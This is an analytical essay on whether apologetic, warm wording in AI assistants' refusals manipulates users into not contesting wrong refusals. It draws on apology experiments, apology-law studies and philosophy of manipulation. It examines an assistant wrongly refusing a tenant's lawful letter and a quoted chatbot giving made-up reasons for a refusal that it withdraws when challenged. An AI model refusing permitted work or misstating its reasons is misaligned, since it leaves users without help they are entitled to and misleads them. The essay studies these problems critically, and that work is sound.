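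The Uber experiment also tested a theory of why apologies work. Customers can't tell directly whether a company is trustworthy, and an apology helps them judge only if an untrustworthy company would be less likely to make it. If apologising is free, every company will do it and a rational customer will ignore it. A coupon costs the company money, so the customer can take it as evidence of trustworthiness. By this reasoning, an apology that a program attaches to every refusal should have no effect. The Uber results fit the theory fairly well, but the eBay results don't. Abeler and colleagues wondered whether the eBay customers had pictured an ashamed person behind the apology, or whether people forgive out of a habit that is hard to override.

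### Saying sorry while saying no

The eBay and Uber apologies were for something that had already gone wrong. In a softened refusal, the speaker expresses regret for something they are still doing and could stop. The closest human equivalent is an apology given with a rejection, which Freedman, Burgoon and colleagues (2017) studied in *When Saying Sorry May Not Help*.

The researchers first asked 1,096 people to write a good way of turning someone down. Depending on the scenario, a colleague wanted to join a weekly lunch, someone from a dating site wanted a date, a new acquaintance wanted to be friends, or a flatmate wanted to share again next year. An apology appeared in 39% of the replies. Small teams of raters then imagined receiving each reply. They found the ones with apologies somewhat more hurtful overall, though not in the dating scenario. In the lunch scenario, the average hurt rating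 was 3.92 out of 7 with an apology and 3.62 without. This doesn't show that the apology caused the hurt, because people who apologise may also word the rest of the rejection differently.

The next two experiments controlled the wording. A fellow student who was secretly working for the researchers declined to do a task with the participant, saying either "No. I don't want to work with you" or the same words with "I'm sorry" in the middle. The participant later chose how much hot sauce the other student would eat, knowing that the student disliked spicy food and that the experimenter would not see the amount. In the first experiment, with 135 participants, those who had heard an apology served an average of 5.82 grams and the rest served 3.19. In the second, with 236, the averages were 9.06 and 5.81. The first difference was only just statistically significant and the second fell short, but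 the two results together were significant. Both groups in the first experiment reported feeling hardly hurt at all.

In a final study, participants watched a video in which Jamie tells a flatmate, Taylor, about having arranged to live with somebody else. The researchers had cut the words "I'm sorry" from half the videos. The table gives the average answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, of the 426 people who correctly remembered whether their video included an apology.

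| Judgement about the video | With apology | Without apology |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor would feel compelled to express forgiveness | 4.27 | 3.53 |
| Taylor would express forgiveness | 4.46 | 4.04 |
| Taylor would feel forgiveness | 3.42 | 3.40 |
| Taylor would feel hurt | 5.20 | 5.21 |
| Jamie was sincere | 3.29 | 4.10 |

Viewers thought the apology would make Taylor act more forgivingly without feeling any more forgiving or less hurt. This is the best evidence so far that objecting feels unkind once somebody has apologised. However, the viewers were predicting a stranger's behaviour, and they may have been describing good manners rather than what people do.

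In the hot sauce experiment, however, students who heard an apology were more hostile when they could show it privately. If users of AI systems behaved similarly, warm wording would reduce arguments in the chat, where users have to reply to the apology, but might increase low ratings, which they can give without replying. A developer who counted only arguments or only low ratings would then misjudge whether warm wording discourages objections.

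Freedman and colleagues suspect that apologies backfire in rejections because the rejection is deliberate. An apology helps if someone spills a drink on you by accident, but makes things worse if they poured it over you on purpose. People may see an AI refusal either way. "I can't" suggests that something prevents the assistant from helping, while a refusal on ethical grounds is plainly a choice.

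Other kinds of softening may work better than an apology. *The Language of Social Rejection* (Freedman, Lutz and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, reports three further studies of phrases such as "nothing personal", with 497, 94 and 1,213 participants. These phrases made both sides feel better, and people preferred rejections that included them. The 2017 results are therefore a poor basis for predicting what would happen if a chatbot softened its refusals without apologising.

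### Sympathy and admitted fault

Lawyers have a practical interest in whether apologies make injured people easier to satisfy. In 2003 the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt published experiments in which university staff imagined that a cyclist had knocked them down and broken their arm. In every version, the cyclist made the same offer to cover their out-of-pocket costs. Some participants also read a partial apology, in which the cyclist said "I am so sorry that you were hurt" and hoped they would feel better soon. Others read a full apology, in which the cyclist also admitted being entirely at fault. About 20 people read each version.

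| Response to the offer | No apology | Partial apology | Full apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept | 52% | 35% | 73% |
| Would reject | 43% | 25% | 13–14% |
| Unsure | 5% | 40% | 13–14% |

The full apology made people more willing to settle, reduced their anger and improved their opinion of the cyclist. The partial apology mostly made them unsure. The groups were so small that a few people changing their minds would alter the percentages considerably. A second experiment with 361 participants found no significant effect of either apology on the decision to settle, although the full apology again improved opinions of the cyclist. According to the University of Illinois, Robbennolt later surveyed more than 550 people and found that apologies generally lowered how much money they asked for, and that apologies admitting fault had more influence than sympathy alone.

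These results are somewhat reassuring for a developer who worries that warm wording dampens objections. Full apologies did the most to make people settle, but an assistant can't sensibly give one while it is still refusing, because admitting that the refusal is wrong would be a reason to write the letter. The warm sentences in wording C are only a partial apology, since they express sympathy and regret but admit no mistake.

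But sympathy alone seemed to work on eBay, where the firm admitted nothing. Robbennolt's second experiment may explain why. When the injury was minor or it was unclear who was to blame, participants thought a partial apology was better than none. When the cyclist was clearly at fault, they thought a partial apology was no better than no apology, and they expected a cyclist who had offered one to be less careful in future. A late parcel that the seller blames on the manufacturer does little harm and leaves the blame unclear, so sympathy would have been most likely to work there.

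The same pattern could apply to the rent letter. The assistant's sympathy may irritate a tenant who has read the statute, while a tenant who hasn't read it can't tell who is at fault and may respond better. This extrapolates from people's opinions of a cyclist, and Robbennolt did not find that those opinions changed how many people settled. It is still a good reason to include both sorts of tenant in an experiment on refusals.

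Russell Korobkin and Chris Guthrie had earlier tested a case even closer to the rent letter, in which students played tenants in a dispute with their landlord over a broken furnace. Students told that the landlord had apologised were about 12% more likely to accept his offer, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The landlord's apology included an excuse about being under pressure, and some students may not have counted it as an apology.

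### The dispute over apology laws

Most American states have passed laws that prevent injured people from using certain apologies as evidence in court. Massachusetts introduced the first in 1986 (Kleefeld, 2017, *Promoting and Protecting Apologetic Discourse through Law*). Most of the debate concerns doctors, who might otherwise say nothing after an error for fear of a lawsuit. The law article *Insuring Apologies* explains that these laws were passed because an apology can calm a victim's anger, make legal action less likely and help the two sides settle. Legislators therefore accepted something like premise 2 and saw it as an advantage.

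Arbel and Kaplan (2016), in *Tort Reform through the Back Door*, accept that apologies have this effect but object to it. They argue that companies can apologise cheaply and strategically, by choosing their most likeable employees and training them in what to say. Victims then drop good claims or settle for a fraction of what they are owed. Companies can expect this, so they have less reason to prevent accidents. This argument is similar to the charge against softened refusals, but Arbel and Kaplan also argue that mistakes become more common when fewer people object to them.

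People who argue that apologies reduce complaints rely mainly on evidence from hospitals. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began requiring staff to disclose errors and apologise for them, the monthly rate of claims fell by 36% and the number of lawsuits by 65%. The average cost of a lawsuit fell from $405,921 to $228,308. Under a Colorado programme that combined apologies with small payments, malpractice claims against the participating doctors fell by half. One patient in the programme, a 66-year-old woman who lost part of her ureter through a surgical error and needed a painful procedure to treat it, settled for $3,898, which covered her expenses.

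Many people who sue doctors say they want someone to admit the mistake, so a defender of apologies could reply that the patients valued the apology more than money. Arbel and Kaplan find this hard to believe when the apology replaces money that a patient needs for further treatment. They propose asking whether the patient would go through the same operation again, knowing everything that would happen. If not, the apology did not really make up for the injury.

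The hospital figures are weak support for Arbel and Kaplan's view. They compare the same institutions before and after a policy change that included disclosure as well as an apology. They also don't show how many of the claims no longer filed were justified. Patients sometimes sue because nobody will tell them what happened, and an honest account may persuade some of them that the hospital did nothing wrong. Arbel and Kaplan themselves say that the evidence on whether apology laws lead to more accidents is inconclusive.

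Comparisons between states have produced conflicting results. The economists Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu, cited by Arbel and Kaplan, found that payments for severe injuries fell by about 17% in states that adopted an apology law. But McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *Sorry Is Never Enough*, concluded that the laws do not reduce doctors' liability. They found little change for surgeons, while doctors who did not regularly operate became more likely to be sued. Arbel and Kaplan cited a 2016 draft of this paper as evidence that payments to victims fell by $65,000, but the published conclusions don't support that.

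An apology might lead to more lawsuits if it alerts patients to errors they would not have noticed. *Why do apology laws fail* (2021) offers another explanation. In its theoretical model, the laws make apologising less risky, so insincere defendants apologise more often. Victims learn to distrust apologies, and fewer of them settle. Apologising in a refusal is even less risky for an AI, so users may learn the same distrust.

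All of the comparisons between states have the same weakness as evidence for premise 2. The researchers knew which states had passed a law but not which patients had received an apology, and permitting apologies may have a very different effect from hearing one.

### Which results apply to AI refusals

The eBay result probably exaggerates how much an apology would reduce objections inside a conversation. An eBay customer who forgives a late parcel gives up very little, because the parcel has arrived and complaining won't make it arrive sooner. A tenant who accepts a wrong refusal goes without her letter. She has more to gain from arguing than the customer had from keeping the rating, because the assistant can still change its answer. The result is a better guide to how an apology affects low ratings, which take little effort and don't get the tenant her letter.

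Freedman and colleagues studied regret about a present decision, but a social rejection hurts mostly because the other person doesn't want your company. The tenant has no reason to think that the assistant dislikes her, so the extra hostility may not appear. The hostility seems more likely to carry over to refusals that judge the user as well as the request. Their participants also had no chance to ask the other person to reconsider, which is what the tenant most needs to do.

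It is harder to know how much an apology's effect depends on it coming from a person. The eBay customers were swayed by an email from a large firm that obviously wanted to restore its rating, so an apology can work without the customer seeing or hearing anyone. But the email was written in the first person, and readers could easily imagine that an employee had typed it, whereas chatbot users know that no employee did. Researchers could test whether this matters by sending customers the same apology under the name of either an employee or an automated system.

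The harm from repeated apologies at Uber probably does not extend to warm AI refusals. Halperin and colleagues attribute that harm to people hearing a promise to improve in an apology for poor service. "I really wish I could" contains no such promise, so a user who reads it for the third time has less reason to feel let down, though she may well be annoyed.

The eBay email also differed from the rent letter in what it asked the customer to do. After apologising, the firm gave a link for withdrawing the rating, whereas wording C asks for nothing and wording D invites an objection. If apologies work partly by making people more willing to do what the writer asks next, D's warmth could lead it to produce more objections than B.

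## Whether softening bypasses or undermines the user's reasoning

Even if an experiment found that warm wording makes people less likely to object to wrong refusals, a critic who calls this manipulation would still have to explain what is objectionable about the way it happens. A common explanation is that the warmth bypasses or damages the user's reasoning. Premise 3 of the charge is weaker, because it is only that the warmth gives the user no reason to accept the refusal. The comfortable waiting room doesn't give people a reason either, but it doesn't harm their reasoning.

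The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, sorts most definitions of manipulation into roughly three groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. The definitions that mention reason are the closest to premise 3. Under the strictest of these, hardly anything an assistant writes could count as manipulation, while the loosest includes even ordinary courtesy.

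### Literal bypass

Under the strictest definition, a manipulator changes what people do without engaging their reasoning. The usual examples are hypnosis, conditioning and subliminal advertising as people imagine them, though the real things are probably much less effective. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) lists the capacities such an influence would have to bypass, which are the abilities to revise beliefs by the rules of logic, judge options by one's beliefs and values, adjust to new information, and act on one's conclusions. He borrows an example from Alfred Mele in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an academic called Beth into working harder, and her rational capacities play no part in the change.

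None of the four wordings of the rent letter works like that. A tenant who reads wording C understands that the assistant is declining and expressing sympathy, and then decides what to do. If she gives up because arguing would feel unkind, she has still drawn a conclusion from what she read.

Conditioning comes closest to bypassing the user's reasoning. Someone who has received hundreds of apologetic refusals might give up as soon as she sees "I'm sorry". But if the assistant has never changed its answer after an apology, giving up is a sensible response to the evidence. The habit would mislead her only if the assistant often changes its answer when someone argues.

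Guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration also pass this test, so passing it says little in favour of softened refusals. Eric Cave's account is slightly broader and includes what he called motive manipulation, which works through motives that people aren't conscious of having. A tenant who gave up because of an unrecognised wish to seem polite might be an example. She would probably recognise the wish if somebody pointed it out, though, so it matters how easily a person can discover what has influenced her.

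### Hidden influence

Hidden influence is the central idea of *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. An influence is covert if people aren't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. We can allow for influences we know about, but we feel tricked when we discover a hidden one afterwards.

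Under this definition, an apology that everyone notices, such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request", could still be manipulative if its influence goes unnoticed. Susser and colleagues think that a cafeteria which puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers. The customers can see the food, but they don't notice that its position affects what they choose. The test for wording C is therefore whether a tenant who wondered why she had given up would easily think of the apology.

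The answer depends on how the apology works. If she held back because pressing on felt unkind, she would probably know it, since people often say that someone was "so nice about it" that they let the matter drop. If "I really wish I could" led her to believe that the assistant had no choice, she would know she believed this but might not remember why, although rereading the reply would remind her. The best candidate for a hidden influence is warmth that prevented her from getting angry. This effect would be the hardest to notice, because she would have to recognize that an emotion was missing and then guess what she would have done if she had felt it.

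Most people do know that polite words calm others down and that companies use them for that purpose. A tenant could apply this knowledge to her own case. But she can know this without knowing that a particular apology has just stopped her from checking the statute, and she can't see what she would have done if she had received wording A.

The philosopher Alan Strudler, also quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers it manipulation when a chain of events has its intended effect only because the person is unaware of the chain. An experiment could help test whether apologies work this way. Before the refusal, researchers could tell a random half of the participants that the assistant's apologies are automatic and may make people less likely to contest its decisions. If the informed participants objected as often under C as under A, while the others objected less under C, the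 apology's effect would seem to depend on people not knowing about it. If the apology reduced objections equally in both groups, it would not be a hidden influence in this sense, though people might still object to it on other grounds.

Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is. We can apply it to wording C by imagining that the assistant adds, "I am saying this kindly because people complain less when I do." Many tenants would then start complaining. If it instead added, "I am saying this kindly because your situation sounds hard," the disclosure would change nothing. Whether C passes therefore depends on why the developer wanted the warm sentences, which the tenant can't find out from the reply.

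Some philosophers think this sort of concealment is central to manipulation. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always give a false impression of their intentions, even when the target can see that they are trying to influence her. On his view, the apology could be manipulative, even though the tenant can see it, if it presented a wish for fewer complaints as concern for her.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He tells her repeatedly that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. She may know exactly what he is doing, yet it still seems natural to say that he manipulated her. If so, a softened refusal could be manipulative even if every user recognised the stock wording and knew its purpose.

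Klenk also points out that if only hidden influence counts as manipulation, an influence stops being manipulation once the target sees through it. This is awkward for software that sends the same sentence to millions of people, because the developer would be manipulating only the readers who didn't notice the effect. The developer could also end the manipulation by teaching users to be suspicious, which Klenk thinks puts the burden on the wrong people. He notes that these results would not follow if attempts to hide an influence counted as manipulation whether or not they succeeded. Susser and colleagues reserve the word for attempts that succeed, but they allow that someone who keeps trying is a manipulative person. The two sides may therefore disagree mainly about what to call the developer's conduct.

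They disagree more about the harm. Susser and colleagues think that hidden influence threatens people's autonomy, their ability to make their own decisions for their own reasons. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy has to be shown by evidence. If they are right, even proof that C works covertly would not show how much autonomy the tenant had lost.

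### Non-rational influence

A looser definition does not require secrecy. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". If it does this by bringing something other than a reason into the person's deliberation, wording C easily counts as manipulation.

Many harmless things would also count as manipulation by this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. A smart suit worn once is very weak evidence of what the candidate is like on other days, and the candidate wears it because it makes an impression anyway. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can put smokers off without giving them any new information. If these are manipulation, then so is a nurse's friendly manner before an injection.

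Shlomo Cohen accepts this consequence. He counts soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation go more smoothly as manipulation, and that description fits many softened refusals. But in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he also denies that manipulation is inherently wrong. A critic who uses a definition as wide as his can show that wording C is manipulation, but can't condemn it on that basis alone.

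Wording A can also bypass the tenant's reasoning. A six-word reply can come across as cold or final, and a tenant who feels rebuked may give up out of embarrassment, which is no better a reason than gratitude. Every refusal has some tone. Defenders of "nudges", small design choices that steer people without forcing them, have used this kind of fact to argue that deliberately choosing an influence isn't manipulative when some influence is unavoidable.

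The encyclopedia's reply is a story about Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, a developer that chose a tone to prevent complaints can't defend it by saying that it had to choose some tone. But the comparison applies only if the developer had a purpose like Jones's, and someone who picks the kinder of two tones usually doesn't.

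### From giving no reason to damaging reasoning

A critic therefore needs to show more than that the warm sentences aren't reasons. The full argument would go like this.

1. Whether the refusal is right depends on tenancy law and on the developer's standards, and the warm sentences contain no information about either.
2. A tenant who drops her objection because of those sentences therefore drops it without having gained a reason to accept the refusal.
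3. Someone who drops an objection in this way responds worse to her reasons than she would have done under neutral wording.

Premise 3 of the charge needs only the first two steps. The last one takes the critic from an absence of reasons to damage.

The first step is weak because sympathy can be evidence. Under wording A, the tenant might suspect that the assistant thought she was trying to cheat her landlord, or that it disliked her tone. Wording C gives her reason to doubt both, so she can stop worrying about how she phrased the request and think about the law instead. But a friendly assistant can misread a statute as easily as a hostile one, so its sympathy is no reason to think it has the law right.

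An apology is a reason to accept a refusal only if it appears more often with correct refusals than with wrong ones. Suppose the invented assistant from earlier, which issues 1,000 refusals, 300 of them wrong, apologises every time. Then 30% of its apologetic refusals are wrong, and the reader learns nothing from the apology. If it instead apologised in 80% of the correct refusals and 40% of the wrong ones, only 120 of its 680 apologetic refusals would be wrong, or about 18%, and the reader would have some reason to accept them. OpenAI's 2024 rule, which required an apology in every hard refusal, matches the first case. Developers probably couldn't achieve the second, because an assistant that could tell which of its refusals were wrong wouldn't make them. Expressions of reluctance may even be a reason to object, since people tend to say "I really wish I could" when a decision is close, and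 close decisions are the ones most worth contesting. The first step of the argument therefore holds.

One objection to the second step is that emotion can help people use reasons they already have. Gorin describes a doctor who slants information for a severely depressed patient so that she makes the choice her own considered judgement supports but her depression makes difficult. The slant isn't a reason, but it brings her closer to acting on her reasons. Warmth could do something similar in wording D. If a user's request really was unlawful, she might skip the explanation when angry, but if the warmth calmed her enough to read it, she could see that it is right and accept the refusal for that reason.

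This seems like a good defence of D when the refusal is correct. It may also work when the refusal is wrong, because a calm tenant can more easily notice that the assistant has the law wrong.

It doesn't apply to wording C, which contains no explanation for a calm tenant to read. It also assumes that users are angry enough to need calming. In the study by Cox and colleagues, people who imagined a blunt correction were only mildly angry, though a real tenant with no heating may well be angrier. Gorin calls the doctor's slant manipulation but doesn't think it wrong, partly because the patient is in no state to respond properly to reasons, whereas an ordinary tenant can respond to them.

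The third step assumes that the tenant would have responded better to her reasons without the warmth. This is doubtful if she would have objected only because wording A made her angry. In another of Gorin's examples, officials frighten the public before proposing a security law, and citizens then give too much weight to their safety. Anger may distort judgement in a similar way, and the reactions that Zheng and colleagues recorded suggest that anger is a poor guide to whether a refusal is wrong. A warm refusal may therefore remove a bad influence on the tenant's thinking.

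A critic can answer that anger doesn't have to be reliable as long as it gets the tenant to look up the law. She is better off spending a few minutes on an unnecessary check than going without the letter because she didn't check.

The experiment proposed earlier would provide some evidence on the third step. The step would be true if warmth reduced only legitimate objections, and false if it reduced only objections to correct refusals. If warmth halved both, users would be no worse at telling wrong refusals from correct ones, but half of those who would have objected rightly would stay silent. The third step remains unproven, whereas the first two are fairly safe for wording C.

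### Making people respond worse to their reasons

Several recent definitions include something like the third step and add a condition about intention. Jason Hanna holds that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. Gorin later defined manipulation (2018) as a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", even if the target's reasoning remains intact. Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. One advantage of these definitions over the looser one is that they don't count the job candidate's suit or the nurse's friendly manner as manipulation.

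The law is on the tenant's side, which gives her an excellent reason to object. On Renzo's account, wording C manipulates her if somebody meant it to make her respond worse to such reasons.

An example in Gorin shows how a kindly meant refusal can do this. Ms Jackson is 90, very ill and unlikely to live more than six months. She demands an expensive treatment for a condition that isn't threatening her life. Her doctor has already decided not to provide it, but doesn't want to hurt or alienate her by saying so. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, and leaves out the more encouraging statement that 90% do. She decides it is too risky and "refuses" it. Gorin finds it plausible that the doctor has manipulated her both into giving up the treatment and into continuing to think well of him.

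The doctor's trick is worse than wording C in one important respect, because Ms Jackson never learns that she was refused, whereas the tenant knows that the assistant has declined and can go elsewhere. She is more like a user who receives the vague partial answers that Zheng and colleagues described as an illusion of compliance. The doctor also knew what he was doing and to whom, while the assistant has misjudged the tenant to be in the wrong.

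The intention would therefore have to be the developer's. A developer might add the warm sentences because it thinks that people in trouble deserve a kind word. It would then not intend to interfere with anyone's reasoning, and C would not be manipulation on Renzo's account, even if some tenants didn't get their letters because of it. A developer might also want to reduce complaints that it believes are unfounded, in which case it would be trying to move users towards the right answer, though in an odd way. The charge of manipulation fits best if the developer wants fewer complaints whether or not they are justified. It then knows that some users are right and intends them to give up along with everyone else, even if it doesn't know that this particular tenant is one of them.

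If training rewards a model for refusals that draw few low ratings, the model may learn to use wording C without anyone intending it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, an algorithm that tries out designs and keeps whichever change users' behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system manipulates people, and those who define manipulation in terms of carelessness can more easily say that it does.

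Renzo's clause about the wrong reason applies even to correct refusals. Suppose a user's request really was unlawful and she gives up because the assistant refused so warmly. She has done the right thing for the wrong reason, so a developer that intended this has manipulated her. Discouraging unfounded objections may save everybody time, but on this account it can still be manipulative.

The encyclopedia's main objection to these definitions is that they don't specify which reasons count. A tenant who has never heard of the law on withholding rent does in fact have a reason to object, but nothing she believes supports it. This hardly matters for wording C. She wants the letter, nobody has told her why she can't have it, and asking would take a few seconds, so her own beliefs give her a reason to ask. Under wording D, the assistant has told her that her plan is illegal. If she believes this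 and gives up, she may be responding quite well to what she knows.

Giving a reason doesn't guarantee that a refusal is free of manipulation either. Gorin imagines a man who plans to tell someone an enormous lie in two months and first gives her sensible advice and sound arguments so that she will trust him. He has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks the good advice was still manipulative because the man cared only about its effect. A developer that added explanations to its refusals only because they keep people quiet, without caring whether they were true, would be open to the same criticism over wording B.

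The table applies each account to the four wordings, on the assumption that warmth does reduce objections.

| Is it manipulation? | A: bare | B: reason and recourse | C: warmth only | D: warmth, reason and recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal bypass | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | No | Possibly, if the developer intends an effect that users can't easily notice | Possibly, on the same condition, but the invitation to object works against it |
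| Non-rational influence | Yes, if its coldness puts people off objecting | Mostly no | Yes, along with much ordinary courtesy | Yes for the warm sentences, no for the rest |
| Worse response to reasons | No, unless the developer chose the coldness to deter objections | No, unless the developer uses explanations only to keep people quiet | Yes, if the developer wants fewer objections regardless of merit | Hard to establish, because the reply tells users how to object |

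## Manipulation as trickery, pressure or carelessness

Someone who gives in to flattery or a guilt trip is usually still reasoning. This is one reason many philosophers define manipulation by something other than its effect on reasoning. They ask what beliefs or feelings the manipulator induces, what the person would lose or suffer by resisting, or how much care the manipulator took. The last question matters most for AI systems, because training can give a model a way of speaking that nobody chose for its effect on complaints.

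### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) pictures beliefs, desires and emotions as three levers inside a person, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant. Desires should fit what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. To manipulate someone is to try to move one of these levers away from the setting the manipulator considers ideal for that person. Noggle wants manipulation to resemble lying in this respect, since someone who says what he thinks is false has lied even if it turns out to be true.

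Wording C of the rent letter could move two of the levers. "I can't", followed by "I really wish I could", may lead the tenant to wrongly believe that the assistant has no choice. She may also feel far more grateful than effortless sympathy warrants. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn so that she will give his wishes more weight than they deserve. A tenant who considers the assistant's regret when deciding whether to argue is also giving weight to something irrelevant.

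Whether C is manipulation then depends on what the developer thinks users ought to believe and feel. If the developer knows that users can change the assistant's answer, but chooses wording to make them think they can't, it is clearly tricking them, because it is trying to give them a belief it considers false. But the developer may instead think that refused users get angrier than the situation warrants, and want to calm them down to a level it considers appropriate. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" rather than manipulation. He gives the example of someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that the listener gives their suffering its proper weight.

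The same test applies to the phrase "I really wish I could." The developer may be sure that its program has no wishes, and so that the phrase is false. But if the developer means it as a courtesy, like "Dear" at the top of a formal letter, it isn't trying to make anyone believe that the program has a wish.

In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Anne Barnhill thinks this definition is nearly right but too broad, because someone can appeal to our self-interest and make us more selfish than we should be without manipulating us. She therefore adds that the response must be of a kind that typically goes against the person's interests, or is likely to in the present context. In her example, a seller who bakes cookies before an open house so that the smell makes buyers like the house more is manipulating them, but a bakery that puts cookies in an open window isn't manipulating passers-by.

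A natural explanation is that you can learn something about the bakery from the smell, but nothing about the house. Sympathy in a refusal can be relevant or irrelevant in the same way. For a user who has asked about suicide methods, a kind word is part of the help they need. But the tenant wants a legal notice, and the assistant's kindness is no evidence of whether she may have one. Dropping a claim out of politeness is also typically against the interests of the person who drops it, so C easily meets Barnhill's extra condition. Her draft keeps Noggle's other requirements, including the one about intention.

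*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) illustrates a problem with letting the manipulator's own ideals set the standard. Its example is Egon, an imaginary egoist who sincerely believes that the ideal state for other people is whichever one serves him. He deceives them and plays on their emotions whenever it suits him, but he never moves anyone away from what he considers ideal for them, so by Noggle's definition he never manipulates anyone. A company that sincerely believed a contented user was a well-served user would also not count as manipulative, however many tenants lost their letters. An ordinary company could believe this, since many judge their service by satisfaction scores.

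### Regret that commits nobody to anything

When people express regret, they often imply that they will try to do better, so C might lead a user to believe that the chatbot will too. That belief bears on whether objecting is worthwhile. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) compare chatbots' apologies with the philosopher Nick Smith's ideal apology, which has twelve features, including a commitment to reform. They find that a chatbot's apology gives the user no information about how the chatbot will behave in future. Many chatbots don't retain the conversation after the user closes it. Magnus and colleagues liken these apologies to the recorded apology that callers hear while on hold with their bank, and they warn that more elaborate chatbot apologies may mislead users.

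Most of their examples concern errors, but one is a refusal. A user asked a chatbot based on a Llama model for links to its sources. The chatbot declined and apologised for any inconvenience. When the user asked why, it said that links might infringe copyright or look like endorsements, and repeated the apology. The user replied that these excuses made no sense. The chatbot then withdrew both reasons, explained that it had instructions not to give links, and apologised again, but still provided no links. The user could not have known from the first two apologies, which were the same, that the chatbot would withdraw its reasons when challenged.

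C could mislead the tenant about the prospect of change in two opposite ways. She might think that an assistant that regrets its refusal will somehow get the problem fixed, and so not report it, although nothing in the conversation will lead to a fix. Or she might wrongly think that the assistant looked for a way to help and found none, decide that arguing is pointless, and so lose the letter.

"I really wish I could" is not literally a promise, and a user accustomed to customer-service phrases may infer nothing from it. Magnus and colleagues make an argument about what apologies mean but did not test what users infer from them. They suggest that a better chatbot might credibly signal what it will do differently. The invitation in B and D to paste in the law does something similar, whereas C leaves the tenant to guess from the assistant's tone.

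### Pressure

Trickery doesn't explain nagging or emotional blackmail, which can work on people who have the facts right. In a 1986 book on informed consent, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms, so he agrees. He could resist, but it would be awkward. They placed such cases between persuasion and coercion and called them manipulation.

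Kindness might also make it awkward to object. Viewers in the study by Freedman and colleagues expected a rejected flatmate to feel more compelled to express forgiveness after an apology. However, Faden's patient gives in because he fears the doctor's displeasure, and wording C removes that fear by assuring the tenant that nobody is annoyed with her. An assistant that scolds is more like Faden's doctor. The 2026 models that Li and colleagues tested judged the request negatively in most of their refusals, although the requests were harmful. A user who has just read that her plan sounds dishonest may find it harder to reply than one who has read that her flat sounds cold. If pressure is what makes a refusal manipulative, scolding refusals may be more manipulative than softened ones.

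The patient also has to see his doctor again, whereas the tenant can close the window and never return. If she objects, she risks only discomfort, which the assistant has done little to create. So the pressure in C is probably slight, though it could be greater for someone who talks to the same assistant every evening and thinks of it as a friend.

It is hard to tell how slight pressure has to be before it stops being manipulative. Even saying "please" puts a little pressure on people. Joel Feinberg's scale of ways to get someone to act runs from outright compulsion to simple requests, with manipulation near the gentle end, but it doesn't show where manipulation begins. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver proposed that a manipulator has given up trying to convince the person in good faith and deliberately applies pressure to what he takes to be a weak point. By that account, saying "please"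 isn't manipulative, and C wouldn't be either unless the developer had calculated that refused users dislike seeming rude.

Most philosophers who write about pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation. Iago, the villain of *Othello*, destroys a marriage with hints and a misplaced handkerchief, without pressuring anyone.

### Mistakes

If trickery and pressure had nothing in common, it would be a coincidence that we call both manipulation. Noggle's later book, *Manipulation* (2025), offers a possible common feature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, Noggle now holds that a manipulator gets people to make mistakes. Trickery gives them a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. The book counts flattery and charm offensives among the everyday examples of manipulation.

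Both kinds of mistake could occur in the rent letter case. One tenant reads wording C, falsely concludes that the assistant has no choice, and gives up. Another believes she ought to ask which law the assistant means, but out of weakness of will she doesn't, because asking feels ungracious after so much sympathy. A third drops her objection because she decides that calling the advice service would be quicker than arguing with a chatbot. She has made no mistake, so on this account nobody has manipulated her.

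The claim about akrasia is the weak point, and Cohen has questioned it. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Taylor, who can't find another cheap room in an expensive city and ends up in a fraternity house full of heavy drinkers. He hates drinking but feels he has to join in to keep his place. Klenk doesn't discuss akrasia here, but Taylor may not be weak-willed, since drinking could be his best remaining choice. Likewise, if a tenant cares more about being gracious than about a letter she could write herself, she acts on her own judgement when she lets the matter drop.

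Noggle also thinks that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. This fits the harm to the tenant quite well, since she loses a letter she was entitled to. It fits less well with the resentment she might feel if she learned that somebody had designed the sympathy to keep her quiet. She would probably resent that even if she had got the letter.

### A matter of degree

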